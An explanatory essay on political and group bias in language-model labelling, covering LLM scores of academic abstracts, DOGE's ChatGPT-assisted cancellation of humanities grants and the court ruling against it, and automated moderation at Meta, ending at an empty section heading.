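Some states still banned interracial marriage in 1965. An abstract calling for an end to those bans took a side in a political dispute, but a model might score it as neutral because almost every American politician would now agree with it. Economic policy has often moved to the right. The top federal income tax rate was 70% in 1965 and 37% in 2025, so a 1965 paper that defended the tax rates of its time could look radical today.

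This could produce some of Manzi's trends even if scholars' distance from the public never changed. If researchers stayed the same distance to the left of the national consensus while it moved left on culture and right on taxes, their cultural writing would move left on the fixed scale and their economic writing would move right. The gap between the two would widen, as Manzi found. The disciplines closest to policy, such as economics and political science, also moved slightly to the right between about 1970 and 1990, when American economic policy was moving in that direction.

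Researchers could separate changes in scholarship from changes in politics by scoring a sample of old abstracts on two scales, the 2025 scale and one built from politicians of the decade in which each paper appeared. Historians would need to check the second set of scores, because a model may be less accurate about the politics of 1965 than about those of 2025.

The scale has the same difficulty with geography. Dolan notes that a British or Australian researcher may use ideas that sound progressive in America but are moderate at home. For example, Britain's main parties have long supported a tax-funded national health service. The share of English-language papers from outside the United States may also have changed since 1960, which would affect the trend in scores as well as their level.

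### Agreement between models and with experts

Manzi reran the analysis with other models, datasets and methods and reports that the findings are unlikely to depend on any one choice. Reruns like these are good at detecting a peculiarity of one model, but they can't detect a bias that all the models share. Write each model's score for an abstract as its true position plus a shared bias b and an error of the model's own:

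model 1 = position + b + e₁

model 2 = position + b + e₂

Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives e₁ − e₂. The shared bias cancels out, so two models could agree almost perfectly even if both scored abstracts a full point too far left.

Another check has the same limit. Manzi had the model score summaries of articles published by known political organisations, and it put each organisation on the correct side. If the correct scores for a conservative and a progressive think tank were 2 and 8, a model biased by one point would give them 3 and 9 and still pass. These organisations also tend to state their aims openly, and such statements are rare in descriptive abstracts.

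City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, notes that language models often lean left. This bias could have led them to either overstate or understate the leftward lean of research. If a model's neutral point is left of center, it might score moderately left-wing positions as neutral, and the 90% figure would then be too low.

Dutta and colleagues had stronger checks for their television scores. They compared the scores with those of trained human raters and repeated the analysis with four more models that had different political leanings. If models with opposing leanings give the same scores, those scores are less likely to reflect the models' own politics. The models may still share associations from similar training text, which is why the comparison with human raters matters.

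The best evidence that models can place political texts well comes from party documents. Benoit and colleagues (2025) asked models to read a whole manifesto, summarise its position on an issue and then score the summary on a defined scale. They covered six dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and the environment. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), the team's own summary, reports correlations with expert surveys that were typically between 0.87 and 0.92, close to the maximum the researchers thought possible.

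A correlation measures whether the models put the parties in the right order and at roughly the right relative distances. Adding a point to every score would leave it unchanged, so even a correlation of 0.92 doesn't show that the centre is in the right place. A model may also recognise a well-known party and rely on its reputation, which the surveyed experts know too. For coalition declarations, the models' estimates fitted standard theories of government formation better than hand-coded ones did. This is some reassurance, because the declarations are compromises between several parties.

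But most abstracts, unlike manifestos, aren't written to state a position. The closest equivalent for scholarship would be to have a panel of academics with varied politics label a sample of abstracts without seeing the model's scores. Comparing the labels from left-wing and right-wing panellists would also show how many abstracts have a position that people can agree on.

### Level, ranking and trend under a biased labeller

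If every score were one point too far left, the effect on the left-leaning share would depend on how many abstracts are just left of centre. In an invented distribution with 45% of the political abstracts at 6, 30% at 7, 15% at 8 and 10% at 5 or below, moving every score one point to the right would cut the left-leaning share from 90% to 45%. One point is only the distance between Joe Biden and Elizabeth Warren on Manzi's scale.

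The finding that right-wing work is scarce is much more secure. After a one-point correction, only abstracts originally scored at 5 or below could be right of centre, and they make up at most about 10% of the total. Manzi's data would then show a literature that is often neutral, sometimes left-wing and seldom right-wing.

A constant shift in the scores doesn't affect comparisons between them. Gender studies would still be 1.9 points to the left of economics, and a rise after 1990 would be just as steep. But economics would move from 5.7 to 4.7, so the claim that every discipline averages left of centre would be false.

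A shift that applies only to certain topics is a bigger problem. Suppose the model adds an undeserved point to any abstract about race, gender or inequality, and that such abstracts make up 90% of the political abstracts in gender studies and 20% in economics. The bias would then account for 0.7 of the 1.9-point gap between the two fields. Correcting for it would not change their order, but a bias of this kind could change the order of criminology (6.2) and public administration (6.3).

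Topic bias can also make a trend look steeper than it is. Suppose inequality papers should average 6 but the model gives them 7, while it correctly gives other papers 5.5. If the share of inequality papers rises from 20% to 50%, the true average rises by 0.15 points and the measured one by 0.45. Inequality has become a more common subject. Hartz and Kaufmann, quoted by Kling, report that papers focusing on it now average about 75% of the total in the top four sociology journals.

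| Conclusion | If every score is one point too far left | If only scores on race, gender and inequality are |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of political abstracts lean left | Could be far too high | Too high, by an unknown amount |
| Few political abstracts lean right | Holds | Holds |
| Every discipline averages left of centre | Fails for economics | Probably holds |
| Gender studies is further left than economics | Holds | Probably holds, with a smaller gap |
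| Disciplines moved left after 1990 | Holds | Probably holds, but exaggerated |

A model could also stretch the scale, pushing both ends away from the centre. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) found this pattern in encyclopedias. It compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, which xAI's language model writes. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative ones' further right. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the apparent conservatism of the biography's author rose about twice as steeply with the politician's own conservatism on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Comparing group averages can make this stretching look like favouritism towards one party. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written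 it, compared with about half of Democrats.

If Manzi's models stretched the scale in this way, the ranking of disciplines and the direction of the trend would not change, but the distances would be too large. Posztos could identify the stretch because voting records measure ideology without a language model.

Manzi found that disciplines further to the left were also more uniform, with a correlation of −0.84 between leftward lean and diversity of viewpoint. Part of this correlation could arise because a discipline whose average is near the top of the range the model uses has less room to vary. If a model rarely uses scores above 8 or below 4, a discipline averaging 6 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, but one averaging 7.6 can't exceed 1.2.

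### Evidence from outside the scale

Ringgenberg, Shu and Werner (2023), in *Is Social Science Research Politically Biased?*, measured a paper's slant by whether left-leaning or right-leaning think tanks cite it. They found that this measure is related to researchers' personal politics, and they regard the relationship as a sign of an ideological echo chamber. The measure doesn't depend on where a language model places the political centre, but it records who finds a paper useful. A neutral study showing that a welfare programme works will attract citations from the left whatever its authors believe.

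*Measuring Efficiency and Equity Framing in Economics Research* gives some support for the trend. It applied language models to the full text of 27,464 economics articles from 1950 to 2021. Articles framed around efficiency became more common until the late 1980s, after which equity gained ground. By 2021, articles with an equity component were about as common as those framed purely around efficiency. The timing resembles Manzi's account, in which economics moved slightly to the right before 1990 and to the left afterwards. The objection about abstracts does not apply, because the study used full texts.

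The two studies aren't fully independent, because both use machine labels. If models tend to score equity language as left-wing, the same change in vocabulary would produce both results. But the economics study found a similar shift after 1990 in the letters that American presidents send with their annual economic reports. The language of economics therefore seems to have changed along with the language of politics, as one would expect if scholars were following the wider debate.

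In Manzi's breakdown, most of the leftward movement came from new authors entering the disciplines, and less came from established authors changing their views. A constant bias in the models can't explain a difference between new and established authors who publish in the same years. The new authors might hold more progressive views, as Dolan's account suggests, or they might choose different topics and use newer vocabulary. Comparing new and established authors who write on the same topic would help distinguish these explanations.

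People have used the scores in arguments about research and its funding. NRA-ILA cites them against public health research on guns, although a discipline-wide average of 6.6 is not evidence that any particular gun study is wrong. Hartz and Kaufmann cite the 90% figure while proposing that 0.5% of the National Institutes of Health's budget go to "heterodox research". Based on the $35.3 billion in grants in 2025, that would be about $176 million a year. Their case would be stronger if it started from the scarcity of right-of-centre work, because that work would still be scarce even if the models misplaced the centre by one point, an error that could halve the 90% figure.

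## Humanities grants that ChatGPT labelled as DEI

A year before Manzi's scores became part of an argument about research funding, two US officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used machine labels to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds museums, archives, scholars and writers. Fox and Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up in January 2025 to cut spending. In March, Fox asked ChatGPT whether each of 1,162 grant descriptions related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose name for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. In early April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

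Scholarly associations and writers sued. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), quotes the spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony at length. This evidence shows what the officials asked ChatGPT, what it answered and what they did with the answers.

### Staff ratings, a keyword list and a prompt

Executive orders in early 2025 required agencies to end funding for DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by rating the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how closely they seemed to relate to these subjects.

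Fox had meanwhile started by searching every grant description for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and admitted under oath that these headings reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. One of the "craziest" was a virtual-reality project about Native American sites in the Southwest.

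According to McMahon, Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants that DOGE could end among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters that started with "Yes." or "No." and then gave a brief explanation. The full prompt, which appears in the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026), also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". It did not define DEI, and Fox testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT received only the short description of each grant in the NEH's spreadsheet, not the grant application.

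Fox combined the results into lists that gave each grant a "Yes" or "No" and a "DEI Rationale". For the grants that NEH staff had flagged, he entered "Yes", which discarded the staff's distinctions between degrees of concern. In its account of the lawsuit, ACLS (2026) says ChatGPT's list replaced the staff's, but Cavanaugh testified that the final list combined the two, and McMahon found the same in the ruling.

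### How many grants were flagged and ended

In *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that ChatGPT analysed 1,163 grants and flagged 1,057, and that DOGE kept 42. The correct total is 1,162, because the descriptions occupy rows 2 to 1,163 of the spreadsheet. The reported total probably includes the header.

McMahon also gives the figure of 1,057, but for grants that DOGE marked as DEI and then ended. Some of these marks may have come from staff, because the final lists included both their ratings and ChatGPT's. If all 1,057 came from ChatGPT, it answered "Yes" to 91% of the 1,162 descriptions it labelled. A rough lower estimate is 60%. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40, for a total of about 1,517, so staff might have flagged the 355 that ChatGPT didn't label. If all of those are among the 1,057, ChatGPT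 supplied about 700 of the marks.

DOGE ended most grants whether or not it had marked them as DEI. Of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, 1,057 were marked and about 420 were not. DOGE spared only 40 other unmarked grants, so it ended roughly nine in ten of the unmarked ones. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" made cancellation almost certain. The spared grants were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

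Sasha Senderovich, a scholar and translator who lost a grant, makes the same point in The Forward's *Lawsuit says DOGE used ChatGPT to flag Jewish-themed humanities grants as ‘DEI’*. He calls it "somewhat misleading" to concentrate on the prompt, because DOGE also cancelled many projects that it had not flagged as DEI.

### The reasons ChatGPT gave

Some of ChatGPT's reasons named a group of people, some cited a word associated with DEI, and others did neither. McMahon quotes all the answers below except the one about the museum's heating and cooling, which comes from Rogelberg's article.

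| Project | Answer | Words in ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction by Soviet Jewish writers | Yes | "Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust" |
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | Yes | "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | "contributions and experiences of Chinese American veterans" |
| War literature for veterans and West Texans | No | "focuses on veterans" |
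| Museum heating and cooling | Yes | "greater access to diverse audiences" |
| Whaling museum exhibition | Yes | "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Edition of ancient Roman laws | Yes | "understanding Roman history and law" |
| Recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | Yes | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |

The $349,000 heating and cooling grant was to replace ageing equipment at the High Point Museum in North Carolina. According to Rogelberg, the proposal said the new system would protect the museum's "varied collections" and help keep them accessible. ChatGPT's answer described this as access for "diverse audiences". The museum had already started work, and its director says it recovered about 70% of the award. ChatGPT flagged only one other of the 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment, at a museum in Vermont, and gave environmental sustainability as the reason.

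ChatGPT answered "Yes" for several projects on Jewish history. One was to use multispectral imaging to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. Its description mentioned insight into "Jewish thought", which ChatGPT gave as the connection to DEI. Another was a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, for which ChatGPT cited gender-based violence, overlooked histories and marginalised voices. When lawyers asked Fox about the documentary, he agreed with the label and added his own reason, that it was "specifically focused on Jewish cultures".

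These reasons are weak evidence of what caused the labels. A language model writes one token at a time, and the prompt required "Yes" or "No" first. Unless the model had reasoned before it began its reply, the explanation came too late to influence the answer. After "Yes", any plausible continuation had to connect the project to DEI, even for an air-conditioning system. If Fox had asked for the reason first, the label could have depended on it.

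The plaintiffs and the judge chose the published examples to illustrate their arguments, so the examples can't show how often ChatGPT gave each kind of reason.

### Why "relate at all" covers so much

A project relates "at all" to DEI if any one of its features does. Suppose a description contains n details, and each has a probability q of having some connection to DEI. If the details are independent, then

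P(at least one connection) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each detail in a grant description has a one-in-ten chance of connecting to DEI, a description with ten details has a 65% chance of at least one connection, and one with 20 details has an 88% chance. A longer description would not make it easier to satisfy a question about the project's main purpose.

Humanities grants are especially likely to count as DEI under the prompt because most of them concern particular people, places or traditions. The law that created the NEH also calls on the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and on its head to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars and institutions. Applicants therefore had good reason to mention inclusion or access, which the prompt picked up, even when their project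 was on another subject, such as whaling.

The phrase "relate to" also does not distinguish studying a subject from promoting a cause. A left–right score can similarly reflect an abstract's topic rather than its position. A history of slavery relates to race whatever its argument, and a book attacking DEI programmes would also qualify for a "Yes". The government accepted in court that NEH staff had rated grants for "promoting DEI", a narrower test.

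The question was a bad one, so broad that "Yes" may have been a defensible answer for many of these descriptions. The Chinese American veterans' project, for example, does have some connection to diversity. The answers about Roman law and the Boston Pops are harder to defend. ChatGPT also seems to have applied the question inconsistently, since it gave different answers for similar heating and cooling projects, although their descriptions were not identical.

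### Comparing ChatGPT with NEH staff

If Fox gave ChatGPT only the grants that staff had rated not applicable, every "Yes" contradicted the staff, and ChatGPT's false positive rate measured against their ratings was between about 60% and 91%. Its false negative rate is unknown, because Fox marked the grants that staff had flagged as DEI without asking ChatGPT about them. Running the prompt on those grants too would have shown whether ChatGPT could tell the two groups apart.

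Part of the high false positive rate must come from the staff and ChatGPT answering different questions. The staff rated on four levels how strongly a grant was related to the subjects in the executive orders, while ChatGPT had to say whether it had any relation to DEI. The staff may also have had reason to rate the grants leniently, since their agency had approved them.

ChatGPT's labels can also be compared with the judgement of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. In sworn testimony, he rejected several of the DEI labels, including those for a project to digitise African American newspapers and another to digitise medical books with movable flaps. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these examples, so his answers don't give an error rate.

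Whether ChatGPT amplified bias depends on whom it is compared with. It labelled far more grants as DEI than the NEH staff had. But Fox's own understanding of which groups DEI covered was at least as broad as ChatGPT's labelling. He testified that the Colfax documentary counted because it was "focused on a singular race", and he described a minority as any "ethnicity, culture, gender". Judging by his testimony, he might have flagged the same projects about Black or Jewish history if he had read every description himself, though probably not the Boston Pops.

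### No matched-text test

Nobody ran a matched-text test on the grant descriptions, so the case cannot isolate bias in the model. The closest comparison is between the two veterans' projects. McMahon concludes that the difference was that one concerned Asian American veterans. That probably explains the labels, but the projects also had different aims. One proposed to honour veterans' service, while the other proposed that veterans and local people read war literature.

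A proper test would replace "Chinese American" in the first description with "West Texan" or "Irish American", and send each version many times in separate requests. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" only for minority groups, it would be treating groups unequally. If it answered "Yes" for every named group, the main problem would be that the question is too broad. The known answers are not enough to tell which is the case. ChatGPT did not flag only projects about racial minorities, since it also flagged projects on Italian American immigrants, photographs of Appalachian residents and a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period.

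McMahon also found that DOGE kept grants about Western European subjects, such as Victorian poets and a German theologian, while ending others about countries in Africa, Asia or South America. This difference is poor evidence about ChatGPT because the comparison uses a list of grants to keep that, according to ACLS, McDonald and a colleague compiled.

The keyword list's bias is visible without an experiment because Fox included the names of groups in it. A search for "tribal" or "gay" finds grants that mention those groups but not otherwise identical ones that don't. The list's separate effect on cancellations is hard to measure, since the same grant could match a keyword, receive a "Yes" from ChatGPT and date from the Biden administration, which DOGE also treated as a reason to end it. Officials also cancelled roughly 420 grants that had no DEI mark, which suggests that their wish to end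 nearly all grants had the largest effect.

### The lawsuit and the testimony about human review

The plaintiffs argued that the cancellations punished grant holders for their viewpoints, discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and exceeded DOGE's legal powers. The government replied that it was carrying out the president's orders, reducing wasteful spending and putting merit first. It denied having classified grants by protected characteristics, and argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT and that Fox had used the tool only to highlight how a grant might relate to DEI.

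Under oath, Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". Cavanaugh said that he and Fox had read the descriptions in the spreadsheet and checked how much money remained, but had not looked at applications or project websites. Fox acknowledged that he did nothing to ensure that what ChatGPT counted as DEI would not discriminate by race. Neither he nor the government could name a grant he had saved because he disagreed with the reason ChatGPT gave. McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review.

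McDonald testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used and did not consider AI suitable for choosing which grants to end. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. McDonald later said he had made the final decision, but McMahon did not believe him. DOGE staff had written the cancellation letters and typed McDonald's signature.

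In May 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on all three grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. She reasoned that ChatGPT's classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She also reasoned that the government had acted unlawfully by ending grants because it believed they expressed a disfavoured view, whether or not the grants really concerned DEI.

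This reasoning settles who was responsible for the labels, but not whether ChatGPT was biased. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That could have happened only if the requests shared a conversation, or if the wording of a single prompt was enough to imply what the officials wanted. ChatGPT also answered "No" for some grants, so it did not always supply a reason.

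The plaintiffs could also have won without any evidence about ChatGPT. McMahon had temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, before she knew ChatGPT had been used, and her finding that DOGE lacked authority would apply even if every label had been correct. The government's first set of 27 documents didn't mention ChatGPT. The prompt and answers emerged only after she ordered the government to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents.

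### Would a written definition have helped?

Research at the California Institute of Technology suggests that giving ChatGPT a definition of DEI would have changed its labels but left many mistakes. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* why terms such as "toxic" and "hateful" need definitions. "You are awful at this" may be toxic under an online game's rules, but it isn't hate speech if the definition of hate speech requires an attack on a protected group.

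They asked models to explain such concepts, then measured how close each explanation was to the dataset's official definition. Models tended to label more accurately when their explanations were close to the definition. Memorising a dataset's text showed no similar benefit. Fox could have done a simple version of this check by asking ChatGPT to define DEI before giving it any grants to label.

The models that Casanova and colleagues tested adjusted their labels to the definition they were given, but better prompts left about two-thirds of their original errors in place. Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. If 600 of ChatGPT's answers about grants were wrong under some chosen definition, the same rate would leave roughly 390 wrong. The real figure could be quite different, because the study was about toxicity, not DEI. Confidence scores wouldn't reliably identify the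 remaining errors, because the models were about equally confident whether or not the definition suited the task.

The choice of definition would matter as much as having one. McMahon quotes a dictionary that describes DEI as values, policies and practices for including and retaining a diverse group of people. An anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction is not a policy of that kind. But McMahon also describes DEI as conveying that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, and she accepts that the anthology has some logical connection to such themes. Fox thought a focus on Jewish culture was enough to count as DEI, while Harriet Murav, the anthology's other translator, told The Forward that American Jews are not a focus of universities' DEI efforts at all.

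A narrow definition of DEI and a question about each project's main purpose would probably have prevented many of the strangest labels, such as those for the heating system and the Boston Pops. ChatGPT might still have labelled projects on Black and Jewish history as DEI if Fox had written the definition, because he considered those labels correct. It would then have followed its instructions more faithfully but still selected grants by the group they concerned. And if DOGE had kept cancelling nine in ten of the grants not labelled as DEI, most of the projects cleared by a better definition would have lost their money anyway.

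## Language models in platform moderation

A large platform's staff can't read every post, so software acts on many labels before anyone has checked them. A person may see the post only if its author appeals, and a biased label may take effect without anyone at the platform noticing. The officials who cancelled the humanities grants had only 1,162 descriptions to label and could have read them all.

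### From a score to a removal

A moderation system typically gives each post a score, such as an estimated probability that the post breaks a rule, and the platform sets thresholds for action. It might remove posts that score above 0.95, show those between 0.7 and 0.95 to fewer people or send them to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. If the platform removes a post, its author can often appeal, and a reviewer or another model then checks the post again.

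The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let R be the harm of removing a harmless post and M the harm of leaving up one that breaks the rules. Removing the post has an expected harm of (1 − p) × R, and leaving it up has an expected harm of p × M. Removal is therefore the less harmful choice when

p > R / (R + M)

A platform that considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss should remove a post only when the model's estimated probability that the post is harmful is above 0.9. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. Both thresholds assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. When a model scores one group's harmless posts too high, more of them cross the threshold, even though the platform applies the same threshold to everyone.

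People usually find out when a platform removes their post and can object, but they may never learn that it has reduced a post's reach. A model can also keep posts away from human reviewers. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used language models to take posts out of the review queue when the company was sure they broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but if a model clears an abusive post by mistake, the post stays online and no reviewer sees it.

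### Meta's change in 2026

In January 2025 Meta said that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had removed too much legitimate content, and that it would focus on serious offences such as terrorism and fraud. In March 2026 it said it would deploy newer AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models.

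Meta promised to switch to the new systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. It left its rules unchanged and said people would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to reach at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

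Meta reported that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and helped reduce user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. None of these results concerned hate speech or political argument, where people find it much harder to agree on whether a post breaks a rule than they do with a fake login page.

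According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. Those reviewers are probably better judges than an average crowdworker, but a model that copies their biases will still pass the test. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the models learned partly from reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. Appeals give a model difficult cases to learn from, but they include only cases in which somebody objected.

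### Published error rates and employees' accounts

Meta's main published measure of wrongful enforcement is precision, the share of its actions against content that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says that in late 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content that people produced. This figure sounds far better than the later one, but the two are compatible because this one is a share of everything posted and the later one is a share of removals. If a platform removes 1% of a billion posts and 91% of those removals are correct, it has wrongly removed 900,000 posts, which is 9% of its removals but only 0.09% of all posts.

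Neither figure shows whether mistakes are more common for one group or subject. If 80% of a platform's removals concern nonpolitical topics and are 94% correct, and the other 20% concern political topics and are 79% correct, the platform could report an overall precision of 91% even though 21% of its political removals were wrong.

Meta also told the Financial Times that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Human reviewers are the right baseline for judging whether automation makes moderation worse, but the error figure combines errors against all groups. Suppose reviewers make 100 errors, 50 against each of two groups, and a model makes 87, with 30 against the first group and 57 against the second. Total errors fall by 13%, but errors against the second group rise by 14%, to nearly twice the number against the first.

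The measured share of posts that break the rules depends on who labels the sample. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that measures violations misses the same kinds of posts as the model that removes them, the measured prevalence will be too low.

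Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was automating moderation too fast and with too little oversight. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* describes one insider's complaint that the models still removed harmless content or hid it from other users. According to heise online, critics inside the company also said it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism and denies that it is automating to save money.

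These accounts give no error rate, so they can't show that the models do worse than the reviewers they replaced. They also don't contradict Meta's figures, since a system with 91% precision still removes a lot of harmless content. The dispute is about how well anyone has measured the errors. Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how such systems work or are tested.

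### Restricted accounts during the 2026 elections

Some of Meta's errors in autumn 2026 had obvious political consequences. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its examples included an automatic translation that turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into ones calling him a future president. It also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts.

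The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Lula won the election, and by 3 November the court had not decided whether to impose a fine.

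Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's explanation. The difference matters to voters whatever caused it, but a technical error can affect one side more. For example, a system that restricts accounts after sudden bursts of sharing will restrict the campaign whose posts spread in bigger bursts. Running the same texts through Meta's models with the candidates' names swapped would show whether the results depended on which candidate was named.

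In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October. The suspension began at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Under either explanation, the system reacted to how the account behaved, not to a biased label on its political content.

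Wallace's cases therefore document automated errors that affected political speech, but they don't show that a language model preferred one side. They also show why a correct decision on appeal may come too late. Meta told the Brazilian court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The No Kings account was visible again in less than two hours, but it had been down for an hour and a half of the day's main events.

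### The same sentences in seven moderation systems

Outsiders can't run controlled tests inside Meta, but they can test systems that other companies sell. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven of these systems on identical sentences. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which score text against a list of offences. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer.

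Fasching and Lelkes built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most also ended with one of 70 phrases that incited hostility or harm. The groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps, and some of the names were slurs. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so groups can be compared on text that is identical except for the name. They also built about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false positives.

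The average score for the hostile sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. These averages are hard to compare directly because the endpoints report their confidence that a text breaks a rule, the language models rated the text on a numerical scale, and Perspective API measures toxicity. A platform could also offset generally high scores by raising its threshold.

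It couldn't do the same for differences between groups. The table gives average scores for hostile sentences about two of them.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
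| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

A platform that removes everything scoring above 0.7 could make different decisions under the same written rules, depending on which endpoint it uses and whom a sentence is about. If a hostile sentence received exactly these average scores, a platform using OpenAI's endpoint would remove it if it were about Christians but not if it were about woke people. With Mistral's endpoint, the platform would remove it in both cases, and with Perspective API, it would leave it up in both.

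The choice of vendor also affects whose posts are removed. A system that is strict about hostility to Christians and lenient about hostility to woke people will remove more posts by harsh critics of Christianity than by equally harsh critics of the left. If these two groups tend to vote differently, the vendor's scores have a partisan effect even when the system has no information about who wrote the posts.

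The rules determine whether a difference between groups is a mistake. Hate speech policies usually protect characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation, but not being "woke", so a low score for attacks on woke people could reflect a narrower definition of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition because they wanted to see what each system would classify as hate speech without one. The disagreement about Christians is harder to explain this way because religion is usually protected.

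Averaged over all seven systems, scores were highest for attacks based on sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77), and much lower for those based on education (0.56) or special interests (0.50). Slurs probably account for part of the gap, because they raise the average of any category that contains them. Scores within the three highest categories also varied less than those for education, class or interest groups. Vendors seem to agree more about the groups that anti-discrimination law has long protected, so changing vendor is likely to matter most for other groups.

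Constructed sentences make the comparison fair, but they are cruder than most real posts, which may be sarcastic or hostile only by implication. The scores for hostile sentences also measure only how much abuse a system catches, so they can't show how often it removes harmless posts. Mistral's endpoint might have caught nearly all the hostile sentences because it recognises hate well, or because it flags almost any sentence containing a harsh word.

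A company that builds its own models faces the same problem whenever it replaces one. According to heise online, Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation, then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Fasching and Lelkes tested neither model, so their results can't show how the switch changed Meta's decisions. Before switching, a company could measure the difference by running the old and new models on the same posts and comparing their labels by target group.

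*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), a paper on ideological bias in hate speech detection, concludes that differences between models are better understood through the censorship in each model as deployed than through safety alignment alone. Platforms therefore have a further reason to test the exact system they will run, since another version from the same developer may behave differently.

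### A two-point difference across 20 million posts

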